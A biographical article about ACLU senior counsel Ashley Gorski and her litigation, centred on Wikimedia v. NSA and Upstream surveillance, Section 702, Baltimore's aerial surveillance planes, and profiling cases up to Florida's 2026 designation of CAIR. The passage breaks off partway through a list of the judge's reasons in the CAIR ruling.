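# Ashley Gorski: her career at the ACLU, from NSA surveillance cases to AI

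## Who is Ashley Gorski, and how did she reach her present post?

Ashley Gorski is an American civil liberties lawyer and a senior counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that litigates and lobbies over constitutional rights. She works in its National Security Project, which handles surveillance, detention, watchlists, profiling and the use of force. Since joining the ACLU in 2013, she has mostly sued governments over how they watch people or single them out. Her cases include *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA*, a challenge to the National Security Agency's searches of internet traffic. In March 2026, she wrote publicly about the government's use of AI for surveillance and filed a court brief on the subject.

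Most of the recorded information about her path to that work comes from short institutional biographies. They agree with one another but share whole sentences, so they are closer to one source than to several.

### Education, clerkships and titles

Gorski graduated from Yale College and Harvard Law School, according to her ACLU biography. Neither that page nor any of the others gives dates for her degrees or her two clerkships. A law clerk works for a single judge, usually for a year or two soon after law school, reading the parties' briefs, researching the law and helping to draft opinions. Gorski clerked for Judge Miriam Goldman Cedarbaum of the Southern District of New York, a federal trial court in Manhattan, where judges manage cases and rule on evidence. She also clerked for Judge Jon O. Newman of the Second Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the trial court's decisions, mostly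 for legal errors.

She also worked at Davis Polk & Wardwell, a large corporate law firm. Older biographies mention only "a New York law firm," but the current ACLU page names it, as does the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ashley Gorski*, an undated page from a free-speech center at Columbia University. None of these sources describes what she did at the firm or how long she worked there.

Gorski joined the ACLU in 2013, the earliest firm date in her career. Her earliest title there on a datable page is Nadine Strossen Fellow, a post named after the ACLU's president from 1991 to 2008. She signed blog posts with that title in early 2015. One was about *United States v. Daoud*, a case on whether criminal defendants may see the surveillance applications that the government makes to a secret court. Another was about a senator's attempt to take back copies of the Senate's report on torture.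 An undated Common Dreams author note, *Ashley Gorski*, also lists her as a Nadine Strossen Fellow. It is unclear whether she joined the ACLU as a fellow.

Gorski was a staff attorney when she published *The Privacy Lesson of 9/11* (2021) in September of that year, and a senior staff attorney by April 2024, according to the ACLU's *Ashley Gorski* page. A September 2025 staff list, ACLU (2025), uses both titles, with "Senior Staff Attorney" in the heading of her entry and "staff attorney" in the text. Her ACLU biography still gave the senior title in January 2026, and she was using it that March.

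Her current title is senior counsel, which appeared on her ACLU page by July 2026. ACLU press releases from October and November 2026 also use it when quoting her on behalf of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group fighting Florida's decision to label it a terrorist organization. Many pages still give her earlier title, including the Knight Institute's and *Ashley Gorski*, her author page at Just Security, an online journal of national security law. Her field does not seem to have changed with the promotion. Her ACLU biography described her work in the same words before and after it, as a mix of surveillance and privacy, discrimination by race or religion, and the First Amendment rights to speak and to associate. It also says she has given expert testimony on US surveillance law in international forums.

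### The National Security Project and its work on AI

The project began as an informal working group inside the ACLU after the attacks of September 2001. It now has a small permanent staff, with seven lawyers on the 2025 list, one of them listed under another ACLU department. They litigate, lobby and publish, and their work covers much more than surveillance. In 2017 the ACLU sued for records of a raid in Yemen that had killed a Navy SEAL and civilians. In October 2026 a lawyer from the project spoke for the families of two Trinidadian men who died when a US missile struck their boat.

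Hina Shamsi directs the project. She was previously a staff attorney there, then advised the United Nations' investigator of extrajudicial executions. An ACLU of Florida release, *Florida Officials Pause Designation of Prominent Civil Rights Groups as Terrorist Organizations*, still listed her as director in July 2026.

Her deputy, Patrick Toomey, matters more for the question of AI. In *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, Toomey (2023) told senators at a US Senate forum on AI and national security on December 6, 2023 that he led the ACLU's work on that subject. He objected that Washington was building two sets of rules. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five weeks earlier, and the draft guidance that followed it asked most agencies to take precautions but exempted "national security systems". Toomey argued that national security agencies' use of AI could do people the most harm,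 since it affects whom the government watches, puts on a watchlist and pulls aside at the border.

One of Toomey's examples was the Automated Targeting System, which the Department of Homeland Security uses to apply secret rules to travelers' data and judge whether they pose a threat. A bad result can lead to a long detention or an unexplained visa refusal, and the department had published nothing on how accurate the judgments were. Toomey also said that the NSA might be using AI to help choose new targets, process intercepted calls and texts, and analyze the communications it collects in bulk, including those of Americans. He had reason to be tentative, because inspectors general had started a review of the NSA's use of AI in 2021 and the public had not seen the results.

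Toomey wanted the national security agencies to follow the same baseline as other agencies. They would have to list their AI systems publicly and assess the effects before deployment, with exceptions only for particular uses that needed them. The proposal lost much of its basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order.

The ACLU had a position on AI and national security, and a person in charge of it, more than two years before Gorski's writing of March 2026. Its 2025 staff list mentions AI in Toomey's entry but not in hers, and her July 2026 biography does not mention it either. Both work on surveillance and on the defense of Asian American scientists whom the government wrongly prosecuted. Gorski is a surveillance litigator who has taken up AI because the agencies she sues are using it, and she does not head the ACLU's AI work.

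### The law her cases turn on

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In most criminal investigations, the police need a warrant to conduct a search, with exceptions such as emergencies. A judge issues a warrant after finding probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and specifies in it what the police may search. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that officers who arrest someone may take his phone but generally need a warrant to search it.

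Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in the 1970s, the government does not "search" a person when it gets certain records from a company to which he has given the information. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey business obtained a man's checks and deposit slips from his banks with subpoenas, which are demands for records that require no probable cause. The Court found no Fourth Amendment violation, because he had already revealed the contents to the banks. It applied the same reasoning in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), where a phone company, at the request of the police, had recorded the numbers that a robbery suspect dialed from his home. The Court held that a caller gives those numbers to the company and accepts the risk that it will share them with the police.

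That reasoning was easier to accept when phone records contained little information. By the time of *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a phone company could give the FBI nearly 13,000 location points showing where Timothy Carpenter, another robbery suspect, had been over 127 days. The ACLU represented Carpenter, and the Court ruled for him by five votes to four. A speaker on *Sand in Trump's Gears*, a Privacy International podcast episode, explains that the government now has to get a warrant from a judge before asking the phone company for such records.

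The majority in *Carpenter* called its decision narrow and kept *Miller* and *Smith* in place, so lower courts have had to work out which records resemble phone location data and which resemble bank slips. The majority also said it was not considering techniques used for foreign affairs or national security. The case concerned records that the government had compelled a company to hand over, and the Court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar data from a broker.

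Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant and requires American companies to help. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the general procedures once a year but does not approve each target. If the NSA targets an engineer in Berlin and a graduate student in Chicago writes to him, the agency may collect the student's email too, though no judge has found any reason to suspect either of them.

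The two sides disagree about principle. The government argues that the target is a foreigner outside the country, whom the Fourth Amendment does not protect, and that any wiretap picks up the people who talk to the target. The ACLU responds that the Americans at the other end keep their rights, and that collection on this scale is nothing like one wiretap. In a release carried by Common Dreams (2012), the ACLU called the result "dragnet surveillance of Americans' international communications".

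Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs most of the intelligence that the United States collects abroad. Collection under the order generally needs no court approval. If the NSA copies traffic from a cable in another country and picks up an American's messages, the limits on what analysts may do with them come largely from the executive branch's own procedures. By contrast, a judge reviews some aspects of Section 702 surveillance each year.

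To challenge such a program in federal court, a plaintiff must first show standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. This is hard for a person who suspects that the NSA reads her email, since the agency does not tell her. The ACLU faced this problem when it challenged the 2008 law on behalf of lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who had to communicate with people overseas. Common Dreams, reporting from the ACLU's side, wrote that the Justice Department argued that the plaintiffs could not sue until they showed that the program had monitored them, and that it refused to disclose whether it had. A panel of the Second Circuit let the case go ahead in March 2011, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). It held that the fear of interception was too speculative, and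 that the plaintiffs could not create an injury by spending money to avoid surveillance, for example by flying abroad to talk to a source in person.

A plaintiff who establishes standing may still lose because of the state secrets privilege, the government's power to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court recognized the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report and the Air Force refused to produce it. The privilege kept out that one document, and the suit could continue. It can also end a suit. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, sued over his secret detention by the CIA, and in 2007 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case because neither side could litigate it without the secrets.

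The ACLU objected to that wider use under both President Bush and President Obama. In a release that Common Dreams (2009) carried, it complained that both administrations had used the privilege to block suits over wiretapping, torture and the secret transfer of prisoners. The Obama administration had just proposed guidelines for invoking the privilege. Ben Wizner, then a staff attorney in the National Security Project, called them a step forward on paper but said the administration was still defending the broader view in court. Bills to narrow the privilege were pending in both houses of Congress, but neither became law.

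The standing requirement and the state secrets privilege are hardest on plaintiffs in combination, because a plaintiff has to prove that an agency intercepted her messages, and the agency may be entitled to withhold the only proof. Gorski joined the ACLU in the year of the *Clapper* decision, and both doctrines later became obstacles in *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

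## What did she argue about NSA surveillance, and what did the courts decide?

Gorski's main case against the NSA, *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA*, rested on the technical claim that the agency cannot pick its targets' messages out of an internet cable without copying other people's messages too. She and her colleagues argued that this copying was an unconstitutional search and seizure. They litigated the case for almost eight years and won twice on standing in the appeals court, but they ultimately lost, and no court in the case decided whether the surveillance was lawful.

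The suit was a second attempt, after *Clapper*. Four months after that ruling, in June 2013, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden disclosed Upstream, and the government later confirmed that it existed. Nine organizations sued in March 2015, according to the ACLU's case page, *Wikimedia v. NSA*. Six of them had also been plaintiffs in *Clapper*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had not, and it had an enormous volume of international traffic, which the earlier plaintiffs lacked. The nine asked the court to declare Upstream unconstitutional and order the NSA to stop it and purge their communications.

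### How Upstream works

The NSA gets most of its Section 702 internet data through another program, PRISM, which takes communications from companies such as Google. Upstream takes them in transit, from the high-capacity lines that form the internet's "backbone". *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2021), the second appeals ruling in the case, describes how the NSA chooses a foreign target and then identifies "selectors" for that target, such as an email address or phone number. A selector cannot be a person's name or a keyword like "bomb". The agency sends the selectors to telecommunications companies, which must help it intercept the matching traffic.

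The sender's device breaks an email into packets, which cross the internet backbone mixed with other people's packets and may take different routes. In its main brief on the evidence, the Wikimedia Foundation (2018) said the NSA's surveillance has five stages: the agency copies packets from a line, filters out those that are wholly domestic, reassembles the rest, scans them for selectors and stores what matches.

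The stored material can include messages between people who are not targets. When several messages travel in one bundle, the NSA keeps the whole bundle if even one message matches a selector and one end of the bundle is foreign. The agency also used to keep messages "about" a target, such as an email between two other people that had the target's address in the text. It suspended that practice in April 2017, after disclosing that it had broken court-ordered privacy rules for years.

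### The argument, premise by premise

Wikimedia had to show that the NSA had copied some of Wikimedia's communications. It argued that its communications cross every international cable, that the NSA monitors at least one of those cables, and that the NSA copies everything on a cable it monitors.

The evidence about Wikimedia's traffic was the strongest. About 49 undersea cables and a limited number of land cables connect the United States to other countries. Wikimedia has more than a trillion international communications a year, with people in every country, so some almost certainly pass through each cable. By the time the parties argued over the evidence, the government no longer disputed this.

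The complaint also included a calculation meant to show that the NSA had almost certainly copied some of Wikimedia's communications. If the chance of the NSA copying any one communication were only one in ten billion, it would still copy about 100 out of a trillion on average, and the chance of its copying none would be practically zero. But the calculation assumes that each communication has an independent chance of being copied. If the NSA used a filter that skipped Wikimedia's addresses, it would copy none of them, however many there were. The trial judge, T.S. Ellis III, called the calculation "incomplete and riddled with assumptions," and the appeals court agreed, though it found that Wikimedia did not need the calculation.

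Wikimedia relied on a declassified 2011 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to show that the NSA monitors an international cable. In it, the court recorded the government's concession that the NSA "will acquire" a domestic message about a target if it travels over "an international Internet link being monitored by NSA." The government answered that the sentence was conditional and did not establish that the NSA monitored any such link, and that the meaning of "international Internet link" was classified. Judge Albert Diaz wrote that even if the phrase could be code for "anything from a chihuahua to a chandelier," a reasonable reader would take it to mean a cable between countries.

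The dispute was mostly about the copying of internet traffic. In 2015 Wikimedia said that the NSA had no technical alternative to copying every packet, because it could not know which ones contained a selector until it had put them back together. The government's expert, Henning Schulzrinne, said that an internet company could set its router to copy only some of the traffic, either by including only chosen addresses or by excluding unwanted ones. He said the NSA could "in theory" run something like Upstream this way without ever touching Wikimedia's communications. He had no inside knowledge of what the NSA did.

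Wikimedia's expert, Scott Bradner, conceded that this was technically possible but thought it very unlikely. The NSA would have to install its own device at the core of a company's network or tell the company's staff what it was filtering for, and the extra work might overload the router. He thought the NSA more likely used a simpler method, such as an optical splitter, which copies everything on a fiber-optic cable by diverting part of the light. A US oversight board had reported that the agency aimed to collect its targets' communications "comprehensively," and skipping large parts of the internet would defeat that aim. The British government, defending similar surveillance before the European Court of Human Rights, had said it needed to intercept everything on a cable.

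After Bradner's concession, Wikimedia argued instead that the NSA copied everything by choice. That is easier to believe than that the agency had no alternative, but harder to prove from public documents, because its choices are classified. Wikimedia also pointed out a weakness in the government's position, which was that Schulzrinne never gave an opinion on how likely the NSA was to be avoiding all of Wikimedia's traffic.

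### From dismissal to the Supreme Court

Ellis dismissed the case in October 2015. He held that the plaintiffs were speculating, as in *Clapper*, because nobody outside the government knew whether the NSA used its equipment to its full potential.

In May 2017, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighboring states, revived the suit for Wikimedia alone. Diaz (2017) explained in *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* that a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint must accept its well-supported facts as true, and that Ellis had weighed the evidence too early. The *Clapper* plaintiffs feared future interception, while Wikimedia described interception that was already happening. It plausibly alleged that its messages traveled "all of the roads that a communication can take" and that the NSA was seizing everything on at least one of them.

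The other eight plaintiffs had too little traffic for that argument. They had to allege that the NSA was copying nearly all text-based communications crossing the border, and their best evidence was an apparent NSA slide showing surveillance at seven points. Two judges found this insufficient. The third would have let all nine plaintiffs continue suing, according to the ACLU of Maryland's *Appeals Court Allows Wikimedia Challenge to NSA Internet Surveillance to Go Forward*.

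Wikimedia then had to produce evidence, and when it asked the government for some, the government invoked the state secrets privilege. Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, claimed the privilege over seven categories of information, including where Upstream operates, how it works and whose communications it collects. Before a 2018 hearing on the privilege, the ACLU wrote that Wikimedia's lawyers had been able to question an NSA official under oath. The lawyers also argued that Congress had provided a way around the privilege in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which in some circumstances requires a judge to examine surveillance records in private. Ellis ruled in August 2018 that a plaintiff could not use this procedure until it had proved that the government had monitored it.

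At a hearing in May 2019, Ellis asked why he should not make the government show him, in a classified setting, how Upstream was structured. A Justice Department lawyer replied that even revealing whether Wikimedia was right would harm national security, according to FCW's *Secrecy impinges on surveillance lawsuit against NSA*. Patrick Toomey, arguing for Wikimedia, said it had so many kinds of communications that "no target, terrorist or spy would learn that they are being surveilled." That December, Ellis ruled for the government, finding that Wikimedia had not shown that the NSA had to copy everything and that, in any case, the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

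The three appeals judges who reviewed that decision in September 2021 divided in an unusual way.

| Question | Diaz | Motz | Rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Wikimedia have enough evidence of standing to avoid losing at this stage? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the surveillance law override the state secrets privilege here? | No | Would wait for the Supreme Court | No |
| Do state secrets require dismissal? | Yes | Would not decide, but had serious concerns | Did not join Diaz's reasoning |

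On standing, the judges disagreed about one word. The 2011 court had written that the NSA will acquire "a" domestic message about a target if the message crosses a monitored link. Diana Gribbon Motz joined Diaz in reading "a" as "any", which implies that the NSA copies everything on the link. Allison Rushing objected that the 2011 court was asking whether the NSA collected domestic messages on purpose, and had no reason to consider whether it collected all of them. The sentence fits both theories, because an agency that filtered traffic first would also pick up some domestic messages. Rushing's reading was better, but Wikimedia needed only a reasonable one to avoid losing before trial.

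On secrecy, Diaz reasoned that the government could not answer the claim that it copied everything on a cable without disclosing how and where Upstream works, and that letting Wikimedia present its half of the evidence unopposed would be "a mockery of justice." He also refused to let a judge check in private whether the government had a valid defense, because a court may not examine information further once it qualifies as a state secret.

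Motz replied that the government had offered two specific defenses. One was that it might not be monitoring any international cable, which Diaz himself had found hard to believe. The other was that it might be filtering out Wikimedia's traffic before copying anything, and she saw no reason a judge could not test that claim privately. She wondered "whether any electronic surveillance case could ever proceed to the merits" under Diaz's approach.

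The lead opinion ordered dismissal on state secrets grounds, but no other judge joined that part of it. Rushing cast the second vote to end the case because she thought Wikimedia lacked evidence of standing. The ACLU describes the result as a state secrets ruling, which is true only of the lead opinion.

Motz had wanted to wait for *FBI v. Fazaga*, in which the Supreme Court was about to consider whether the surveillance law displaces the privilege. In March 2022 the Court held unanimously that it does not. That August, Wikimedia asked the justices to hear its case and rule that the privilege did not permit dismissal when so much evidence was public. They declined on February 21, 2023. The refusal set no precedent, so the Supreme Court has never decided whether Diaz or Motz was right.

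### Gorski's part in the case

Gorski was on the legal team throughout, but Toomey argued the case. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Reporter's Transcript* (2015) lists her among six lawyers for the plaintiffs at the first hearing. Toomey addressed Judge Ellis, who scolded him with "you're not on the stump!", according to PEN America's *Wikipedia’s Lawsuit Against NSA Internet Vacuum Has First Day in Court*. Toomey also argued both appeals and the 2019 hearing.

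Gorski is listed first among the national ACLU lawyers on the Wikimedia Foundation's *Plaintiff’s Reply Brief in Support of Its Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2018). This may mean that she led the work on it, though the order of names does not prove who wrote what. The foundation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its request to the Supreme Court, lists Toomey as counsel of record and Gorski among the other lawyers.

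In a blog post quoted by Courthouse News, Gorski called the 2017 ruling a "landmark victory for Wikimedia" and said it was a step toward scrutiny of secret, warrantless spying "in the public courts." The case advanced on standing, but the courts never decided whether the spying was legal.

### Her evidence in the Irish High Court

In early 2017, while the first *Wikimedia* appeal was pending, Gorski was an expert witness in Dublin on the same surveillance law. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The commissioner took the matter to the Irish High Court because Facebook made the transfers under standard contracts that the EU had approved, and only the EU's Court of Justice could strike down that approval.

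Schrems called Gorski as a witness to explain US surveillance law. She testified that Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 permit very broad surveillance, and that the standing requirement and the state secrets privilege leave Europeans very little chance of a remedy in American courts. She knew these obstacles from practice, but she was not neutral, since she was also a lawyer in a pending suit against the NSA.

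Facebook's two experts on US law saw more protection in the system. Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on President Obama's surveillance review group, emphasized safeguards that do not depend on individual lawsuits, such as the surveillance court, inspectors general and congressional oversight. Stephen Vladeck, also a law professor, focused on remedies and thought the commissioner had underestimated them. The later *Wikimedia* rulings of 2017 and 2021 showed that a plaintiff could get past *Clapper*, as Vladeck's more hopeful view suggested, but the outcome of the case fits Gorski's account better. In 2020 Vladeck filed an amicus brief supporting Wikimedia.

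In October 2017 Justice Caroline Costello found that the United States carried out "mass indiscriminate processing of data" under PRISM and Upstream, whether the surveillance was called mass or targeted. She also found the commissioner's concerns about remedies well founded, and she later sent eleven questions to the Court of Justice. The commissioner had called her own experts, so Costello's findings cannot be attributed to Gorski's testimony alone.

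In July 2020, the Court of Justice left the standard contracts in place but required companies and regulators to stop transfers where the data would not have adequate protection. It also struck down Privacy Shield, a separate arrangement under which thousands of companies sent data to the United States. The judges held that Section 702 and the executive order did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no rights they could enforce against the US authorities in court. An ombudsperson in the State Department could not make up for this because she had no power to bind the intelligence agencies.

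President Biden responded to European pressure in October 2022 with an executive order that set new limits on surveillance and created a review body for complaints from abroad. The European Commission approved a replacement for Privacy Shield in July 2023. Wikimedia's American lawsuit had ended five months earlier without producing a new way to file complaints.

### Section 702 in 2026

After the lawsuit ended, the dispute moved to Congress, where it has mainly been about searches of data the NSA has already collected. The FBI can search Section 702 data for an American's communications without a warrant, even though the law does not allow the government to target Americans. In April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House on a 212 to 212 vote, and Congress renewed the law for two years.

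A federal judge in Brooklyn then sided with the reformers in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a terrorism case. She held that the FBI had needed a warrant to search the data for the defendant's communications, but she let the government keep the evidence. The ruling became public in January 2025. Criminal defendants have an advantage over Wikimedia in challenging this surveillance because the government has to notify them when it uses evidence from Section 702 against them.

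When the law came up for renewal in April 2026, lawmakers from both parties held out for a warrant requirement, and Congress extended it by only ten days, according to Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Congress later moved the deadline to June 12. Attempts at another temporary extension failed amid opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The law lapsed on June 12, and the foundation celebrated in McKinney's *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (2026).

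The lapse did not stop the surveillance. McDaniel (2026) explained for NPR, in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, that collection may continue until the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's current yearly approval expires. Companies still had to hand over communications. Some lawmakers worried that companies would go to court and stop cooperating while they waited for a ruling, but people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail. An approval granted before the lapse cannot last beyond June 2027, and the court cannot grant another unless a law is in force.

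## What have her cases on aerial surveillance and profiling achieved?

In June 2021, the Fourth Circuit ruled for Gorski's side in a case over Baltimore's surveillance planes, holding that they violated the Fourth Amendment. The same court ended *Wikimedia* without deciding whether the surveillance in that case was lawful. Her cases on discrimination and association have gone less well in court. One ended in a large settlement for a scientist, but a trial judge dismissed a suit over religious questioning at the border, and another judge mostly refused to block two Florida laws.

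### What Baltimore's planes recorded

In 2016, news reports revealed that Baltimore police had been secretly flying camera planes over the city with an Ohio company, Persistent Surveillance Systems. A public outcry ended the flights. In December 2019, the police announced a new program as a six-month trial. Arnold Ventures, a private foundation, paid for it.

Chief Judge Roger Gregory (2021) described the system in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. Several planes circled the city, taking one picture a second, and each picture covered about 32 square miles. They flew at least 40 hours a week and could record about 90 percent of the city for about 12 hours a day, weather permitting. A person appeared as a single pixel, so the pictures showed no faces. The contract limited the planes to daylight and low resolution, though the technology did not require either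 limit.

After a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, the police could ask the company's analysts to find the scene in the images and follow the dots forward and backward in time. A report might show where a car had come from, where it stopped afterwards, whom the driver met and where those people went. The contract also let the company connect its software to the police department's street cameras, gunshot detectors and license plate readers, so a camera on the ground could supply a face or plate number that the aerial images didn't show.

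The company was supposed to keep the images for only 45 days. The Policing Project, a New York University group that the police had asked to audit the program, found that for the first three months the company kept all of them indefinitely. After that it still kept most of them, because a single police request preserved a whole day's recording.

### Why following a dot was a search

The plaintiffs were a Baltimore advocacy group, Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, and two activists. One of them, Erricka Bridgeford, visits the scenes of shootings soon after they happen, which made her more likely than most residents to appear in the data. They sued in April 2020, before the trial flights began. Judge Richard Bennett refused to stop the flights, and a divided three-judge appeals panel upheld his decision that November. The panel gave weight to the city's high crime rate and the newness of the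 program, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and it reversed the decision by eight votes to seven.

The case depended on two lines of Supreme Court decisions. In 1983 the Court let the police use a radio beeper to follow a car on a single trip without a warrant. In *Carpenter* it protected the record of a person's movements over a longer period, because that record reveals habits, friendships and beliefs that no single trip would. Bennett thought the planes were more like the beeper. They lost sight of people indoors and at night, so he believed the police could not use them to follow anyone from one day to the next.

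Gregory thought this underestimated how predictable people are. If analysts follow a dot from a crime scene to a house, where it stays until dark, they can start again from the same house the next morning, and the address also suggests a name. The plaintiffs had submitted a 2013 study of phone location records from about 1.5 million people, in which four randomly chosen points were enough to single out 95 percent of them. The study showed that a few points can distinguish one person's trail from all the others, but not that they reveal the person's name. The police, however, would also have an address, a plate number or a witness, which would often supply the name.

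The majority therefore held that the police conduct a search when they access the images, even though nobody can be identified from the images alone. Bennett had called the planes just another investigative tool and accused the plaintiffs of lumping separate tools together. Gregory answered that *Carpenter* had involved the same kind of inference, since the FBI had to combine phone records with other information to work out where the suspect had been. The Supreme Court still treated obtaining the phone records as the search, because the records made the inference possible.

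Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, in the main dissent, objected first that there was nothing left for the court to stop. The planes had last flown in October 2020, a new mayor opposed them, the city had canceled the contract, and the company had deleted about 86 percent of the images. Gregory replied that the police still had the remaining images and reports on about 200 cases, and that an injunction could keep them from looking at that material.

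Wilkinson argued that the program tracked only short trips in public, where people have little claim to privacy under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court had allowed the police to photograph a fenced yard from a plane without a warrant, so he could not see how tracking blurred dots on a street could be worse. He said the majority had come close to banning all warrantless tracking of public movements. Gregory answered that the older cases concerned a look at one chosen place, while Baltimore had built a record of everyone's movements that the police could search later. The phone records in Carpenter's case also had gaps and located him only to within an area of up to four square miles.

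Wilkinson had a point about the evidence, since the trial record ran to fewer than a hundred pages, but the evidence that emerged later favored the plaintiffs. The audit described one case in which investigators watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and another in which they followed a car for three days and through eleven stops. The city explained that when it denied tracking people over several days, it had meant continuous tracking. The audit was not in the record and the majority did not rely on it, but it undercuts the dissent's claim that the program could not follow people from day to day.

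The judges also disagreed less about privacy than the vote suggests. Five of the seven dissenters joined the part of Wilkinson's opinion that defended the program as constitutional, but Rushing and Diaz did not. Diaz, who wrote the *Wikimedia* opinions, called the constitutional question close and dissented only because he thought the appeal was moot.

Local politics had already grounded the planes before the ruling. The ruling matters mainly as a precedent for federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, and the ACLU drew on it in its 2026 brief on AI surveillance. It leaves unclear how courts should treat networks of cameras on the ground. Wilkinson warned that cities would turn to systems like Chicago's, which has at least 35,000 cameras and can follow a license plate across the city. Gregory distinguished fixed cameras from the planes because fixed cameras generally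 capture single trips, but that distinction weakens when software links thousands of them.

The victory was a team effort in which Gorski had a substantial part. Brett Max Kaufman of the ACLU argued the case before the full court, and Gorski was one of the lawyers on the brief. The ACLU's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2020) lists her second among the national ACLU lawyers, after Kaufman.

### Three cases on discrimination

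Gorski has worked on religious profiling cases since her first years at the ACLU. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cases for Ashley Marie Gorski* lists her as a lawyer for the plaintiffs in *Raza v. City of New York*, a 2013 challenge to police surveillance of Muslims. The case ended in a settlement that restricted such investigations.

*Kariye v. Mayorkas*, filed in 2022, raised a similar complaint about questioning at the border. An imam from Minnesota and two other Muslim Americans said that when they came home from abroad, officers had asked them whether they were Muslim, which mosque they attended and how often they prayed. They argued that the questions violated their religious freedom and singled them out for their faith. The government cited its broad power to question travelers and its interest in preventing terrorism. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit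 in 2023, and the plaintiffs appealed. Gorski's ACLU biography lists the case but doesn't report a win or a settlement.

*Chen v. United States* ended in a settlement, without a ruling on whether the government was liable. Sherry Chen, a Chinese American hydrologist, forecast floods for the National Weather Service in Ohio. Federal agents arrested her in 2014 on charges that she had taken restricted data about dams and lied to investigators. Prosecutors dropped the charges before trial, but the Commerce Department, which runs the weather service, fired her. She sued for malicious prosecution and false arrest, with Gorski among her lawyers. In November 2022 the government agreed to pay about $1.8 million, with $550,000 from the Commerce Department and the rest as an annuity over ten years. The ACLU calls it one of the largest settlements the department has ever paid.

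*Xi v. Haugen*, another of Gorski's cases, has already done more for other scientists than a settlement, which compensates one person and leaves the law as it was. Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, sued after prosecutors accused him of sharing technology with China and then dropped the case. In 2023 a federal appeals court let him pursue claims against the United States, though not against the individual FBI agent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed his suit as ongoing in December 2025.

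In *Shen v. Simpson*, four Chinese immigrants and a real estate firm are challenging a 2023 Florida law that bars most people domiciled in China from buying property in the state unless they are US citizens or permanent residents. Some visa holders may buy one home, but not within five miles of a military site. The plaintiffs argued that the law discriminates by race and national origin, violates federal housing law and intrudes on the federal government's control of foreign affairs. Florida replied that the law is based on a buyer's domicile, not race, and that it protects the state from the Chinese government.

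Judge Allen Winsor refused to block the law in August 2023. An appeals court temporarily protected two of the buyers in February 2024, but a divided panel upheld Winsor's refusal in November 2025. The panel held that the immigrants lacked standing to challenge the purchase ban because they lived in Florida and meant to stay, so they were not domiciled in China and the ban did not apply to them. The plaintiffs lost the appeal, but the ruling may help immigrants in the same position buy homes. In December 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing, with Gorski as a lawyer for the plaintiffs.

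### Florida's terrorist designation of CAIR

The newest of these cases has moved fastest. In December 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis issued an executive order that labeled the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) a terrorist organization and barred it and its supporters from state contracts, jobs and funds. Florida argued that the order did not target speech and only kept state resources from terrorist groups and their supporters, according to WUSF's *CAIR v. Ron DeSantis and the State of Florida* (2026). A federal judge blocked the order in March 2026, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by pressuring others to cut ties with CAIR. DeSantis appealed.

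Florida then enacted HB 1471 on April 6, according to Duke Law's *CAIR v. DeSantis*. The law created a procedure for designating "domestic terrorist organizations". The state's chief of domestic security notifies the group, the group may object in writing, and the governor and Cabinet vote on the designation. Nobody has to charge the group with a crime. Once a designation takes effect, anyone who knowingly gives the group "material support", which includes providing services, risks up to 30 years in prison, according to the Knight Institute (2026). The ACLU says other penalties under the law go up to life imprisonment.

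CAIR and its Florida chapter sued on July 1, the day the law took effect. The judge dismissed the suit on October 1 because their fear of designation had been speculative in July, the same obstacle the *Clapper* plaintiffs faced. But two days before the dismissal, the Cabinet had voted to designate both groups, at a meeting where their lawyer was present but could not speak. They filed a new suit within hours of the dismissal.

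The state contends that the two groups are fronts for Hamas and the Muslim Brotherhood. The groups deny it, and Florida has not charged either with a crime. Winsor, by then chief judge, took over the case in October. In the Northern District of Florida's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on November 4, he considered only whether the groups were likely to win on the constitutional claims they had raised at this stage, without deciding whether the state's allegations were true. He agreed that the law was "novel—and perhaps unprecedented" and that it would close their Florida operations, but held that novelty alone does not make a law unconstitutional.

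His reasons for refusing most of the relief were as follows, by the ACLU's account:

- On due process, the groups had not shown that an appeal to a state court was an inadequate safeguard. They had a right to such an appeal and had chosen not to use it.
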